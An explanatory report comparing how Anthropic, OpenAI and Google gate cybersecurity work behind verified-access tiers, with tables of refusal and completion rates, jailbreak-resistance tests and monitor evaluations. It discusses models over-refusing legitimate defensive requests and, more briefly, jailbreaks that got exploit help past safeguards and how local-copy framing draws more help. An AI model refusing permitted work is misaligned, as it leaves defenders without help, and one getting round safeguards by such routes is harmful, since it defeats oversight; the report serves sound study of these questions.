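In late October 2026 OpenAI began telling Blue users with personal accounts that, from the end of November, it would use data from their sessions "to improve our models", including the safeguards against misuse. According to Johnson, this would apply even to people who had set their accounts not to share data. Researchers objected that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company would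 use the data to prevent abuse. The original notice was much broader than Matin's description, so anyone whose living depends on their methods should probably read the final terms before choosing a personal account.

### Work for clients

An ordinary approval from either company covers only internal work, but penetration testing firms spend nearly all their time on other people's systems. A firm with Red Team Access from Anthropic can't use it on a client's network until Anthropic approves external use. Bug bounty hunters working for themselves don't need that approval, because Anthropic counts their research as internal if they follow the bounty programme's rules.

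Anthropic approves each service or product separately and aims to decide in about a week. A testing firm usually applies to offer a managed service, in which its own staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A firm can also apply to sell a product built on Claude at the Defense level, as long as customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic began reviewing such products between October and early December. It still does not accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for serving clients without approval.

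OpenAI excludes "externally offered security services" from ordinary Daybreak access, but it lets customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization. The two rules are compatible if the second is meant for cases such as a company testing a supplier's system with the supplier's consent. OpenAI doesn't say so, however, and a small consultancy could easily read the second rule as covering its client work.

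OpenAI has the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program for that work. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) lists members including the consultancies Accenture and PwC, the testing firms NCC Group and SpecterOps, and security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Cisco. Partners can use Blue or Red, depending on the job, in managed services, client engagements and their own products. The client doesn't get access to the model. The partner uses it within limits agreed with the client for each engagement, and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them.

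Other security companies can ask to join, but most of the members OpenAI names are large. Anthropic's published route looks easier for a small firm, although it involves two applications, and the wait for the first is currently more than two weeks.

### The role of governments

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. An applicant must show that it is authorized to test the kind of system in question. It must also list what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the government can veto an applicant. It says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

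Anthropic intends this tier for small teams that attack critical infrastructure, with permission, to test its security. Few organizations should need it. Running a power station doesn't qualify a company, and Anthropic points most such operators to Defense Access.

OpenAI has a separate application route for governments, but its help pages don't mention any role for them in deciding on other applicants. The company has discussed its security models with the US government, and CyberMaterial reports that in June OpenAI stressed that talks about GPT-5.5-Cyber's abilities and future releases were continuing. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published on 3 September 2026, OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidized Daybreak access, training and technical support for organizations that protect essential services in the United States and elsewhere.

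### Models that approval does not loosen

An approved customer can still get the standard safeguards if she picks the wrong model. OpenAI's terms of 30 November 2026 were as follows.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, except for Blue users in an organization approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
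| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Blue alone therefore doesn't give a researcher looser safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model. OpenAI's help page of 21 November had no exception for GPT-6 Astra either, though the company said it was working on extending looser safeguards to Blue customers. Nine days later, it had done so only for Blue users in organizations that also have Red approval. An independent researcher without such an organization has to choose between Astra with the ordinary safeguards and an older or smaller model with looser ones.

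Anthropic's Defense Access is more generous in this respect because it includes Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but its list of models does not include Fable. A verified user whose work keeps triggering Fable's filters would probably do better to switch to Mythos than to wait for Fable to become more permissive.

Neither programme removes every safeguard. Anthropic's list of forbidden aims still applies in all three tiers, as do its usage policy and its safeguards in other fields, such as biology. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy applies to both Blue and Red, and some higher-risk work may be refused even with Red.

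### Turning access on, and losing it

On most business accounts, OpenAI's Daybreak stays off after approval until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects. People who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through ChatGPT then have to switch it on themselves before making a request. For GPT-6.1 Terra, API requests that don't specify Daybreak get the standard safeguards.

OpenAI suggests that approved customers test their access by asking for a proof of concept for a publicly documented flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, to be run only on a local machine. If the model refuses, the customer may be using the wrong account, an old API key or the wrong model, or may have reached a limit that applies to everyone. OpenAI warns that a refusal "does not by itself confirm that access is missing". Some approved users will have been using the standard safeguards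 without realizing it, which makes complaints from approved users harder to interpret.

Anthropic's business customers assign access to particular roles or workspaces, except on a Team plan, where every user gets it automatically and the customer can't restrict it to security staff. In Claude Console, every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 users in the higher tiers. If an organization goes over its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes enough people.

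Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it turns down can try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user reports losing Blue after more than a month because of a fault that OpenAI had confirmed. The user says that support staff told them to verify again, the new check returned "ineligible", and the staff said they could not change the result. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason that it didn't disclose. Still, a researcher could lose access mid-project and find that support staff can't restore it.

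### Cloud providers and Google's own model

Customers who buy a model through a cloud provider still face these checks. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell access to Claude, and their customers have to link their cloud accounts to Anthropic's verification portal before they can apply. They get access to Mythos about five business days after approval. Amazon's Bedrock is the most restricted. It doesn't yet support human review of the requests that Anthropic's automated systems flag, so for now only organizations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there. Bedrock customers can also get Daybreak with OpenAI's approval, but the model identifiers OpenAI lists for Bedrock are for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber, not the newer models.

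Google also let only selected users run Gemini 4 Carbon when it appeared in late October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. A limited launch differs from a verification programme, because a company may choose its first users for commercial reasons or to test a product, and the model won't necessarily refuse less security work for them.

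## Reverse engineering, vulnerability discovery and exploit writing compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let ordinary customers use their models to fix known flaws in their own code. They differ on riskier work, and their documents are unclear about much of it, especially studying compiled software and writing proofs of concept.

*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced Google's own programme for vetted defenders, the Fairwind Program, on 2 September. The programme is meant to give governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms early access to Google's security models, and it had more than 650 partners at launch. Google doesn't divide it into defensive and offensive tiers, and people who download an open-weight model such as Llama 4 have no tiers to apply for, so the comparison below covers three companies.

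The table shows the lowest access level at which each company's documents place each task. Unless a cell gives another date, Anthropic's entries are from 2 December 2026, OpenAI's from 21 November and Google's from late November. A model won't necessarily refuse a task that its developer doesn't name.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis | Defense Access; open to all on Fable 5 in principle (summer 2026) | Daybreak Blue | Fairwind |
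| Reverse engineering of other compiled software | Not named | Named, but not assigned to a tier | Fairwind |
| Finding flaws in one's own source code | Open to all on 24 October; no longer named | Code review open to all; vulnerability discovery under Blue (August) | Open to Google Cloud customers |
| Testing other people's live systems with permission | Red Team Access; bug bounty research in every tier | Daybreak Red | Fairwind, if it counts as threat simulation |
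| Confirming a known flaw | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue | Fairwind |
| Writing a proof of concept | Unclear, either Defense or Red Team Access | Daybreak Red, though Blue allows most in OpenAI's tests | Not named |
| Building an exploit chain | Probably Red Team Access | Daybreak Red | Not named |
| Running an exploit on a live target with permission | Red Team Access; Specialized Access for critical infrastructure | Daybreak Red | Not named |

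### Malware analysis

All three companies treat malware analysis as legitimate defensive work. When Anthropic explained Fable 5's filters in summer 2026, it classed reverse engineering malware as benign, along with log analysis and patching, so any block on such work was probably a false positive.

In October, however, Anthropic warned ordinary users of its publicly available models that the filters might interrupt malware analysis, and it now lists malware analysis under Defense Access. This is compatible with the Fable list, which describes what Anthropic wants its filters to do, while the help page describes what customers should expect. Analysts who work on malware every day would benefit from applying for verification.

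OpenAI offers ordinary customers threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system), code review, patching and general defensive work. It adds malware analysis at Daybreak Blue. It also mentions malware analysis as an example of offensive testing, presumably because red teams study real malware to imitate it. In the spring, OpenAI had grouped malware analysis with penetration testing and large-scale scanning as work that could enable real harm.

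Anthropic's rule is harder to apply when analysts need to alter a sample, as they sometimes do to make it run in an isolated lab. For Fable 5, the rule prohibits modifying or debugging malware as well as developing it. Anthropic probably means fixing malware so that it works better for an attacker. But reverse engineers routinely use debuggers too, and when the model steps through a trojan and edits it, a filter may not be able to distinguish an analyst's work from an attacker's.

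### Other compiled software

People also reverse engineer ordinary programs, such as router firmware or an old application whose source code has been lost. In April 2026, OpenAI offered binary reverse engineering as a feature of GPT-5.4-Cyber, which only customers in its highest tiers could use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

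By 7 May, customers no longer needed the special model for binary reverse engineering. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the filters on the general GPT-5.5 model would refuse verified defenders less often for a list of tasks that included it. OpenAI didn't mention the task when it introduced the Blue and Red tiers in August. Its November help page lists reverse engineering as an example of authorized offensive testing, but doesn't assign it to either tier.

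Blue probably still covers at least some reverse engineering. It replaced the verified access that OpenAI offered in May, and OpenAI said in August that Blue removes the system-level filters. But a customer who reads only the current help page could reasonably conclude that reverse engineering requires Red, which independent researchers can't apply for.

Anthropic's tiers and Fable list don't name any reverse engineering except that of malware. The nearest thing to a rule on other kinds is that a request may switch to an older model if it asks Opus 5 or 5.5 to scan a compiled program instead of source code. This may be because people who have a program's source code are more likely to be responsible for it.

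Many people take programs apart for reasons other than finding flaws, such as recovering an undocumented file format or finding out what data an app sends to its maker. Anthropic's lists contain nothing against this, and the filters may well allow it. Anthropic places game modding and cheating, which often involve reverse engineering, outside the scope of Fable's cyber filters. Separate filters may still block some out-of-scope activities.

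Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* allows vetted partners to do reverse engineering and malware analysis for defence or academic research. Google doesn't say what ordinary Gemini users may do.

None of the three companies says whether a customer may compare a program before and after a security update, although defenders do this to write rules that detect attacks on machines that haven't been updated yet. Anthropic cites the risk of exploits built from security updates as a reason for blocking automatic exploit generation on Fable 5, but doesn't mention comparing the two versions.

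### Flaws in source code

According to Anthropic's help page on 24 October 2026, all users could still look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. By 2 December, Anthropic had shortened its list of work that needs no verification, leaving only reviewing code, patching known issues and triaging security alerts.

This was probably an edit for length, not a new restriction. Threat modelling disappeared from the list at the same time, and there is little reason to restrict that. The help page for Opus 5 and 5.5 also still allows source code scanning. But maintainers no longer have an explicit assurance in the current list, and "review code" could mean anything from checking style to searching hard for exploitable vulnerabilities.

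For Fable 5, Anthropic classifies vulnerability discovery by how hard the flaws are to find. It treats searching for flaws that other models or tools can already find as low-risk dual use. It expects to allow many such requests, though it admits that it still blocks a large fraction of low-risk ones. It calls searching for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find "high-uplift" and aims to block it. The classification doesn't depend on who owns the code, so the maintainer of an image-decoding library might get help finding obvious bugs but not the subtle one that a well-funded attacker would look for.

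The rule is difficult to apply because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone finds it. A filter has to estimate the difficulty from the request and what the model is doing.

The boundary also moves as other companies release better models. In its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to the flaw before any other tool could find it, Anthropic would have rated the jailbreak as serious. The same result today would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By this reasoning, the release of GPT-6 Astra in September should have made more flaws acceptable for Fable to find, though that depends on whether Anthropic counts abilities that Astra's safeguards keep from most of its users.

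OpenAI pays more attention to the scale of the search. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that ordinary Astra users can get secure code review and patches. But OpenAI restricts "scaled agentic vulnerability research" to customers with trusted access. It doesn't specify how many agents, projects or hours make a search scaled. Reviewing one small library should fall well below the limit, but checking every program a company uses may not.

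OpenAI has also changed its description of the Blue tier. In August it listed vulnerability discovery as one of Blue's main uses, but the November page instead mentions vulnerability triage and code review, and lists "controlled vulnerability research" under Red. OpenAI doesn't explain how research differs from discovery. It may mean that Blue users can search for bugs in their own products while Red users investigate new kinds of attack, but a Blue user who finds something unexpected could easily move from the first activity to the second.

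Google gives ordinary customers the most direct permission. Any Google Cloud customer can run CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing flaws, on their own code with publicly available models. Fairwind partners can run it with a specialized model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. But the permission is specific to CodeMender, which is designed to produce patches. Google doesn't say how Gemini should respond to someone who asks it to find flaws but doesn't want to fix them.

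Another difficulty is that most companies rely on open-source libraries that somebody else maintains. Anthropic's October wording covered only the user's own source code. OpenAI limits Daybreak to software and systems that customers own, operate or have explicit permission to test or analyse. An open-source licence generally lets anyone study the code, so it may count as permission, but neither company says so. Anthropic explicitly lets verified customers in every tier search other people's software on their own initiative if they report what they find through coordinated disclosure, which gives maintainers time to prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public.

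### Other people's live systems

Anthropic and OpenAI reserve penetration testing of live systems for their offensive tiers. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse to test production systems under Blue, even without the system-level filters.

Google lets Fairwind partners carry out "authorized threat simulation" and lists penetration testing teams among the staff who may use its security model, so it evidently expects some offensive work. But it doesn't say which techniques a simulation may include or whether the target can be a live system.

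Anthropic allows some early steps without verification. On Fable 5, it classes scanning publicly accessible systems and listing the services they run as low-risk dual use. It classes the penetration test that might follow as high-risk and blocks it.

Anthropic's treatment of bug bounty hunters is less consistent. For Fable 5, it put bug bounties in the same high-risk group as penetration testing. Under the October tiers, individual hunters can get Defense Access, which covers independent bounty research. But hunters who probe a company's live website do much the same work as penetration testers, and Anthropic doesn't list penetration testing under Defense Access. Claude will probably help these hunters examine and confirm a suspected flaw but refuse some of the more aggressive steps, which Anthropic doesn't specify.

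### From confirming a flaw to chaining exploits

To security teams, *validation* can mean checking whether a server runs a vulnerable version of some software, testing whether a patch works, or attacking a copy of the system to see whether the attack succeeds. The first two rarely require an exploit, but the third does.

OpenAI lists patch validation under Blue and exploit validation under Red. Anthropic lists vulnerability validation under Defense Access and exploit development under Red Team Access. Anthropic also says people may need to be verified to do work such as validating exploits, but doesn't say which tier they should choose. Google's security model verifies the flaws it finds, but Google doesn't say whether users can see or keep what the model used to verify them.

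OpenAI's documents conflict on proofs of concept. According to Campus Technology, the company said that the broadly released version of Astra would refuse to create them. For verified customers, the November help page lists proof-of-concept development as a use of Red, but in OpenAI's tests, models with Blue completed about nine in ten requests for proofs of concept.

The most likely explanation is that Blue allows a simple proof of concept for a published flaw, while the help page refers to more advanced work. OpenAI made a similar distinction in May. It let verified customers use GPT-5.5 to write a proof of concept for a published flaw, but suggested that partners might need GPT-5.5-Cyber to write one for coordinated disclosure, where the flaw is usually still secret.

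OpenAI's tiers differ most clearly in how they treat exploit chains, which combine several flaws to get past successive defences. For ordinary customers, OpenAI restricts this work with filters. Under Blue, the models themselves refuse nearly all of it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, specifically to be better at building chains.

Anthropic doesn't mention chains, but they seem to count as exploit development, which would put them under Red Team Access. Specialized Access adds research into "the highest-severity techniques", which Anthropic doesn't define. The Fable list included exploits that work without any action by the victim, and escapes from virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain whatever runs inside them). Anthropic classed both as high-risk along with ordinary exploit development, so a red team can't tell from this list whether it needs Specialized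 Access for them.

### OpenAI's React example

In its May post, OpenAI showed how its models responded to two requests about CVE-2025-55182, a serious flaw in part of React, the website-building tool. CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. React's developers had announced the flaw five months earlier, on 3 December 2025.

The first request was for a proof of concept and a document explaining it. The second was to test the exploit by running a harmless command on a live target. OpenAI published these outcomes:

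| Model and access | Proof of concept | Live target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default access | Refused | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5, verified access | Wrote it and ran it locally | Refused |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not shown | Wrote a tool for the target and ran it on a local test service |

OpenAI showed two ways in which default GPT-5.5 could refuse. In one, the user saw a message that the system had flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, with suggestions to rephrase the request or apply for verification. In the other, the model declined to write an exploit and offered alternatives, such as a tool to check for vulnerable versions, rules for spotting attacks in server logs, or a description of the flaw without exploit details. These alternatives could have been enough for a maintainer who only wanted to know whether her site was affected, but not for someone who needed to show a sceptical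 manager that the flaw was real.

With verified access, the same model produced a deliberately vulnerable demonstration server, an exploit and a document explaining the attack and how to prevent it. It then offered to add a patched version for comparison. It refused to move on to a live target but offered to help check whether the user's own systems were exposed.

GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with the live-target request. It wrote a tool to attack the named domain and reported that it had tested the tool by compromising a local service. The domain was a placeholder, and the published output doesn't show an attack on a real outside system, but the response shows that the model would help with one.

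The user didn't claim in either request to own the website or to have permission to test it. OpenAI had checked the customer before granting access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, and in this example the model asked for nothing more. Verified GPT-5.5 didn't ask who owned the target either, so it might also have refused a company that wanted to test its own live server.

OpenAI chose the example to illustrate its tiers, and a single pair of requests can't show how consistently the models behaved. But the boundary between a local demonstration and a live system still seems to apply in Blue, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused to test production systems.

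### The same requests under Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic hasn't published a comparable example, so how Claude would handle the two requests can only be inferred from its lists. Fable 5's filters should block the proof of concept for unverified users, because Anthropic aims to stop exploit development on that model. With Opus 5.5, the request might go to the older Opus 4.8, which could answer or refuse.

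Defense Access would probably let a customer check whether a server has the React flaw, and might allow a minimal demonstration. But the request in OpenAI's example was for a working exploit that runs code on someone's server. That sounds more like exploit development, so Anthropic would be more likely to require Red Team Access.

If so, an independent maintainer could get this proof of concept from an OpenAI model with Blue but not from Claude, because individuals can't get Red Team Access. This difference could matter a lot to people who maintain software alone. But Claude's filters may be more lenient than the list suggests, which only testing would show.

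The outcome might have been different in July, when Anthropic offered only one level of verified access, which could lift the block on exploiting vulnerabilities.

The live-target request would require the owner's permission and Red Team Access, or Specialized Access if the target belonged to a system for transferring money between banks.

### Evasion, persistence and stolen credentials

Once an exploit works, attackers usually go on to hide from security software, make sure they can get back in, and steal passwords to reach other machines. Red teams copy these techniques to find out whether the defenders notice.

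For Fable 5, Anthropic put persistence and attacks on credentials in the high-risk dual-use group, with exploit development. It put evading security software in the prohibited group, though it acknowledged that defenders do this regularly. OpenAI treated all three alike. It said in May that safeguards would still block stealth, persistence and credential theft for customers with verified access to GPT-5.5.

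Customers with access to OpenAI's more permissive models can get help with more requests, but models differ in what they refuse, even within the same access tier. In August, OpenAI published responses to a request for a Mac program that would get around the system's password protection and decrypt Chrome's stored cookies. A thief can use such cookies to get into the victim's online accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused both with the filters and under Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was available only through Red, also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the same tier, complied.

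Anthropic now includes adversary emulation and offensive tool development in Red Team Access. A team can hardly imitate an attacker who avoids detection without trying to avoid detection itself. Anthropic's current list of activities forbidden in every tier doesn't mention evasion, but the list is not exhaustive, so Anthropic may still block it. A red team whose next engagement depends on evasion should ask Anthropic whether it is allowed before promising the client anything.

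## What developers' own tests show

With the same verified access, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every task in OpenAI's test of finding and patching vulnerabilities but only 2% of the requests in its test of advanced attacks. A completion rate therefore depends on the requests the developer chose as well as on the model.

### Requests for advanced attacks

OpenAI's August 2026 test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, covers advanced offensive requests such as chaining exploits, bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges on a system. OpenAI added a result for GPT-6 Astra in September.

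| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Daybreak Blue | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Under Blue, Sol runs without the system-level filters, so the model itself must be refusing nearly all of these requests. It probably doesn't lack the ability to complete them, because GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on the same model and completed 95.0%.

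It is harder to tell what the filters contribute under default access. They may block many requests that the model would refuse anyway, in which case removing them would barely change the result. They could still be useful against someone who has found a way around the model's training.

The source of Astra's refusals is also less certain. In August, OpenAI said that Blue removes the filters, but it wrote in Astra's system card that trusted access keeps monitoring and some blocks in place. Classifiers may therefore have blocked some of the requests that Astra didn't complete.

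The two Red models show how much training can change the rate within one tier. GPT-5.5-Cyber failed to complete more than four in ten requests, even though OpenAI offered it only to vetted defenders. OpenAI says security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

OpenAI treats a high rate as a success for GPT-5.6-Cyber and a low rate as a success for Astra under Blue, because it considers these requests outside Blue's purpose. The rate is therefore not a false-positive rate, which would require OpenAI to separate requests that a legitimate user with that access should be able to make from those the model should refuse.

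OpenAI didn't say in its August announcement how many requests the test included. If there were 200, the difference between 1.5% and 2.0% would be a single request, which is too small to support a conclusion. The difference between 2.0% and 95.0% is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

The scoring is also unclear. In August, OpenAI described the test as measuring how often models "will respond", but in September it reported how many requests Astra "fully completes". A model that explains an attack but leaves out the code has responded without fully completing the request. OpenAI doesn't explain how it counts such answers, which are probably common because it trains its models to offer safe alternatives.

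### The same model writes exploits in a benchmark

In the same August announcement, OpenAI reported results on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine used by Chrome, into working exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber when both had the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol with Blue therefore attempted to develop exploits in a benchmark, although it had refused nearly every request for an advanced attack.

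OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The setting may account for much of it, because ExploitBench gives the model an isolated copy of the software, while OpenAI's example of a request that Sol refuses under Blue is a penetration test of a production system. The benchmark also supplies the flaw and its patch, so the work looks like research on a flaw that has already been fixed.

If this explanation is right, researchers could get more help by working on a local copy. It also means that a high benchmark score doesn't show that a customer can get the same help. Developers usually run these benchmarks to find out what a model can do, and they often reduce or remove the safeguards first.

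A model that refuses less isn't necessarily better at the work either. In another of OpenAI's tests, models had to find vulnerabilities in a software project, develop a proof of concept and write a report. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI attributes to Cyber's reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed. A maintainer who needs a clear bug report might do better with Sol, if it doesn't refuse the request.

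### Everyday defensive work

The Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate doesn't measure the ordinary defensive work that Blue is meant for. OpenAI published separate results for some of that work in Astra's system card.

| Task and model | Default access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Proof-of-concept exploits, GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
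| Red-teaming, GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue, both models also completed 100% of the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. This is encouraging for defenders, but because both models scored perfectly, the test can't show which is more useful on harder work.

Astra follows the pattern already seen with Sol's proofs of concept: most of the refusals under default access disappear with Blue.

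The red-teaming figures are more surprising because Astra completed about three-quarters of the tasks with Blue, although OpenAI's November help page reserves penetration testing for Red. The test may have included milder tasks, such as planning an exercise or attacking a practice system, or the models may allow more than the help page suggests. The percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

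Most Blue customers also couldn't get the Astra results in the right-hand column. When Astra launched in September, OpenAI planned to introduce less restrictive safeguards through Daybreak within weeks, but at the end of November Blue alone still didn't provide them. An independent researcher with Blue can therefore expect a result closer to 2.4% than to 92%.

A completion rate also doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts, so when a model with Blue fails to produce one in ten proofs of concept, either could be the cause. The distinction matters less under default access, because the Blue results show that the models can do nearly all of these tasks.

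OpenAI discusses no results for Blue on malware analysis or reverse engineering. Astra's high score on SRE-Bench doesn't show how often the released model would refuse to reverse-engineer a customer's router firmware.

### Safety scores and jailbreak tests

OpenAI also publishes scores for how safely its models handle cybersecurity conversations. Each response gets a score from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe and allowed). The tests use real chats, artificial agent tasks and "semi-synthetic" agent tasks, which OpenAI bases on real activity. Within each category, OpenAI averages the results from several sources of test data, giving each source equal weight regardless of its size.

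The last column of the table comes from a different test. It shows how often the models refused harmful cybersecurity requests written as jailbreaks.

| Model | Real chats | Artificial agent tasks | Semi-synthetic agent tasks | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.963 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.970 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 91.5% |
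| GPT-6 Sol | 0.957 | 0.998 | 0.984 | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.951 | 0.997 | 0.987 | 87.5% |

Astra's score of 0.970 on real chats is an average that could reflect a few clearly disallowed answers or a larger number of borderline ones. It doesn't mean that Astra refused 97% of harmful requests. A model that refused everything would probably score close to 1, since refusing is safe, but it would be useless to a security team.

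The results also depend on the test data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for a ChatGPT update on 6 August, compares two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. The August version scored 0.999 on real data, up from 0.981 for the July version, but the score on synthetic data fell from 0.998 to 0.982. Someone who saw only one of these results could reasonably conclude that the update had made the model safer or less safe, depending on which one they saw.

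OpenAI kept the July version in Codex, its coding tool, when it introduced the August version in ChatGPT, so two researchers who both thought they were using GPT-5.6 Sol could have been using models with different refusal behaviour. In its announcement of the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate four days later, OpenAI didn't specify which version it had tested.

OpenAI also used different reasoning settings for the two measurements. It ran the August safety tests at the lowest setting, because most people use the model that way, and measured the completion rate at the highest publicly available setting. Longer reasoning may change how a model responds to a request, so the two sets of results might differ even if the prompts were identical.

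OpenAI tested jailbreak resistance with prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat its earlier models. Those models were bound to do badly, so the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol probably exaggerates Astra's improvement. Astra's result is still some evidence that its resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks, because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data.

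OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals for these results are 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Intervals of that width suggest a test of roughly 350 prompts, if OpenAI tried each prompt once. The gap between the two models is much too big to be due to chance.

A higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement. GPT-6 Luna refused more of the cybersecurity jailbreaks than the larger GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

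OpenAI ran the tests in the table without its production filters, but it also attacked Astra with the safeguards switched on. Previously reported jailbreaks didn't lead to any successful exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI also found new jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, and says it added mitigations for them. Its testers had advantages outsiders would lack, including access to the model's reasoning and to internal safeguard policies.

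Four private companies also tested the safeguards and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to get the model to provide forbidden kinds of help while leaving it capable enough to do the work. A single harmful answer might not meet those criteria, so the testers may still have gotten one.

### What the tests show about false positives

OpenAI publishes a score for how well its models avoid refusing harmless biology requests. Astra scores 0.978 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.989, where 1 is the best possible score. The matching cybersecurity table has no such score and covers only whether the models' responses were safe.

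OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests in general. But this result could hide a problem in cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests look unusually alike. A model that answers questions about recipes and history may still refuse to explain a crash in an image decoder.

A biology test in the same system card is more informative because it covered both dangerous and harmless requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran the test with the models' safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%, which means it refused nearly five times as many of them.

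Similar figures for cybersecurity would be much more useful to defenders than a safety score, because even a small false-positive rate can disrupt an agent's work on a long task. Suppose a filter checks an agent's work 100 times and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one interruption is about 63%. In practice the errors probably cluster, so some tasks would run uninterrupted while others would stop repeatedly.

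OpenAI also tests the monitor that screens Astra's conversations, mainly on cases meant to be difficult. These include borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real use, conversations found by its investigators, and synthetic examples. This is a sensible way to find out whether the monitor misses dangerous requests, but it can't show how often the monitor interrupts ordinary work, because ordinary work makes up little or none of the test.

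The best measure for defenders would be the share of legitimate security requests that each layer refuses, reported separately for default and verified customers. OpenAI would need experts to judge which requests were legitimate, and the experts would sometimes disagree. It could still publish results for clear cases, such as patching a known flaw or analysing malware in an isolated lab.

### Why the scores can't rank developers

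OpenAI's figures are most useful for comparing its own models and access tiers within a single test. Even its own scores can't always be compared across system cards. In both the August and September cards, OpenAI warns that scores on a related set of safety tests are generally not "directly comparable" with those from earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

Comparing models from different companies is harder. A tester would need to send OpenAI's models, Claude and Gemini the same requests and grade the answers in the same way. The tester would also need comparable access to each, because a verified OpenAI customer and an unverified Anthropic customer should get different answers.

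Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree on what counts as dual-use. Anthropic classifies vulnerability discovery on Fable 5 partly by how hard the flaw is to find, while OpenAI restricts large-scale searches. A request to find one very subtle bug in a small library might be high-risk under Anthropic's rules and ordinary code review under OpenAI's. If each company reported that its models completed 90% of low-risk requests, the two figures could cover quite different work.

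Companies can also report shares of different totals. Anthropic's estimate for its cryptanalysis filters is a share of all Opus sessions, while OpenAI's 2.4% for Astra is a share of proof-of-concept requests. Most Opus sessions have nothing to do with cryptanalysis, so the filters could affect a tiny share of all sessions and still interrupt many of the people who design cryptography.

Rerouted requests and partial answers make refusal rates harder to compare, because two companies could give equally useful help but count it differently and publish very different rates.

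Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Cyber in early November and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Both models are newer than any in the tables above, and either may refuse different requests from those Astra refused in September.

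## What independent experiments found

In one 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request to attack a set of dummy web pages but none of the requests to attack much more realistic ones. Outside researchers can find differences like this by giving the same requests to models from several companies and varying the wording or the target.

### Requests from student defenders

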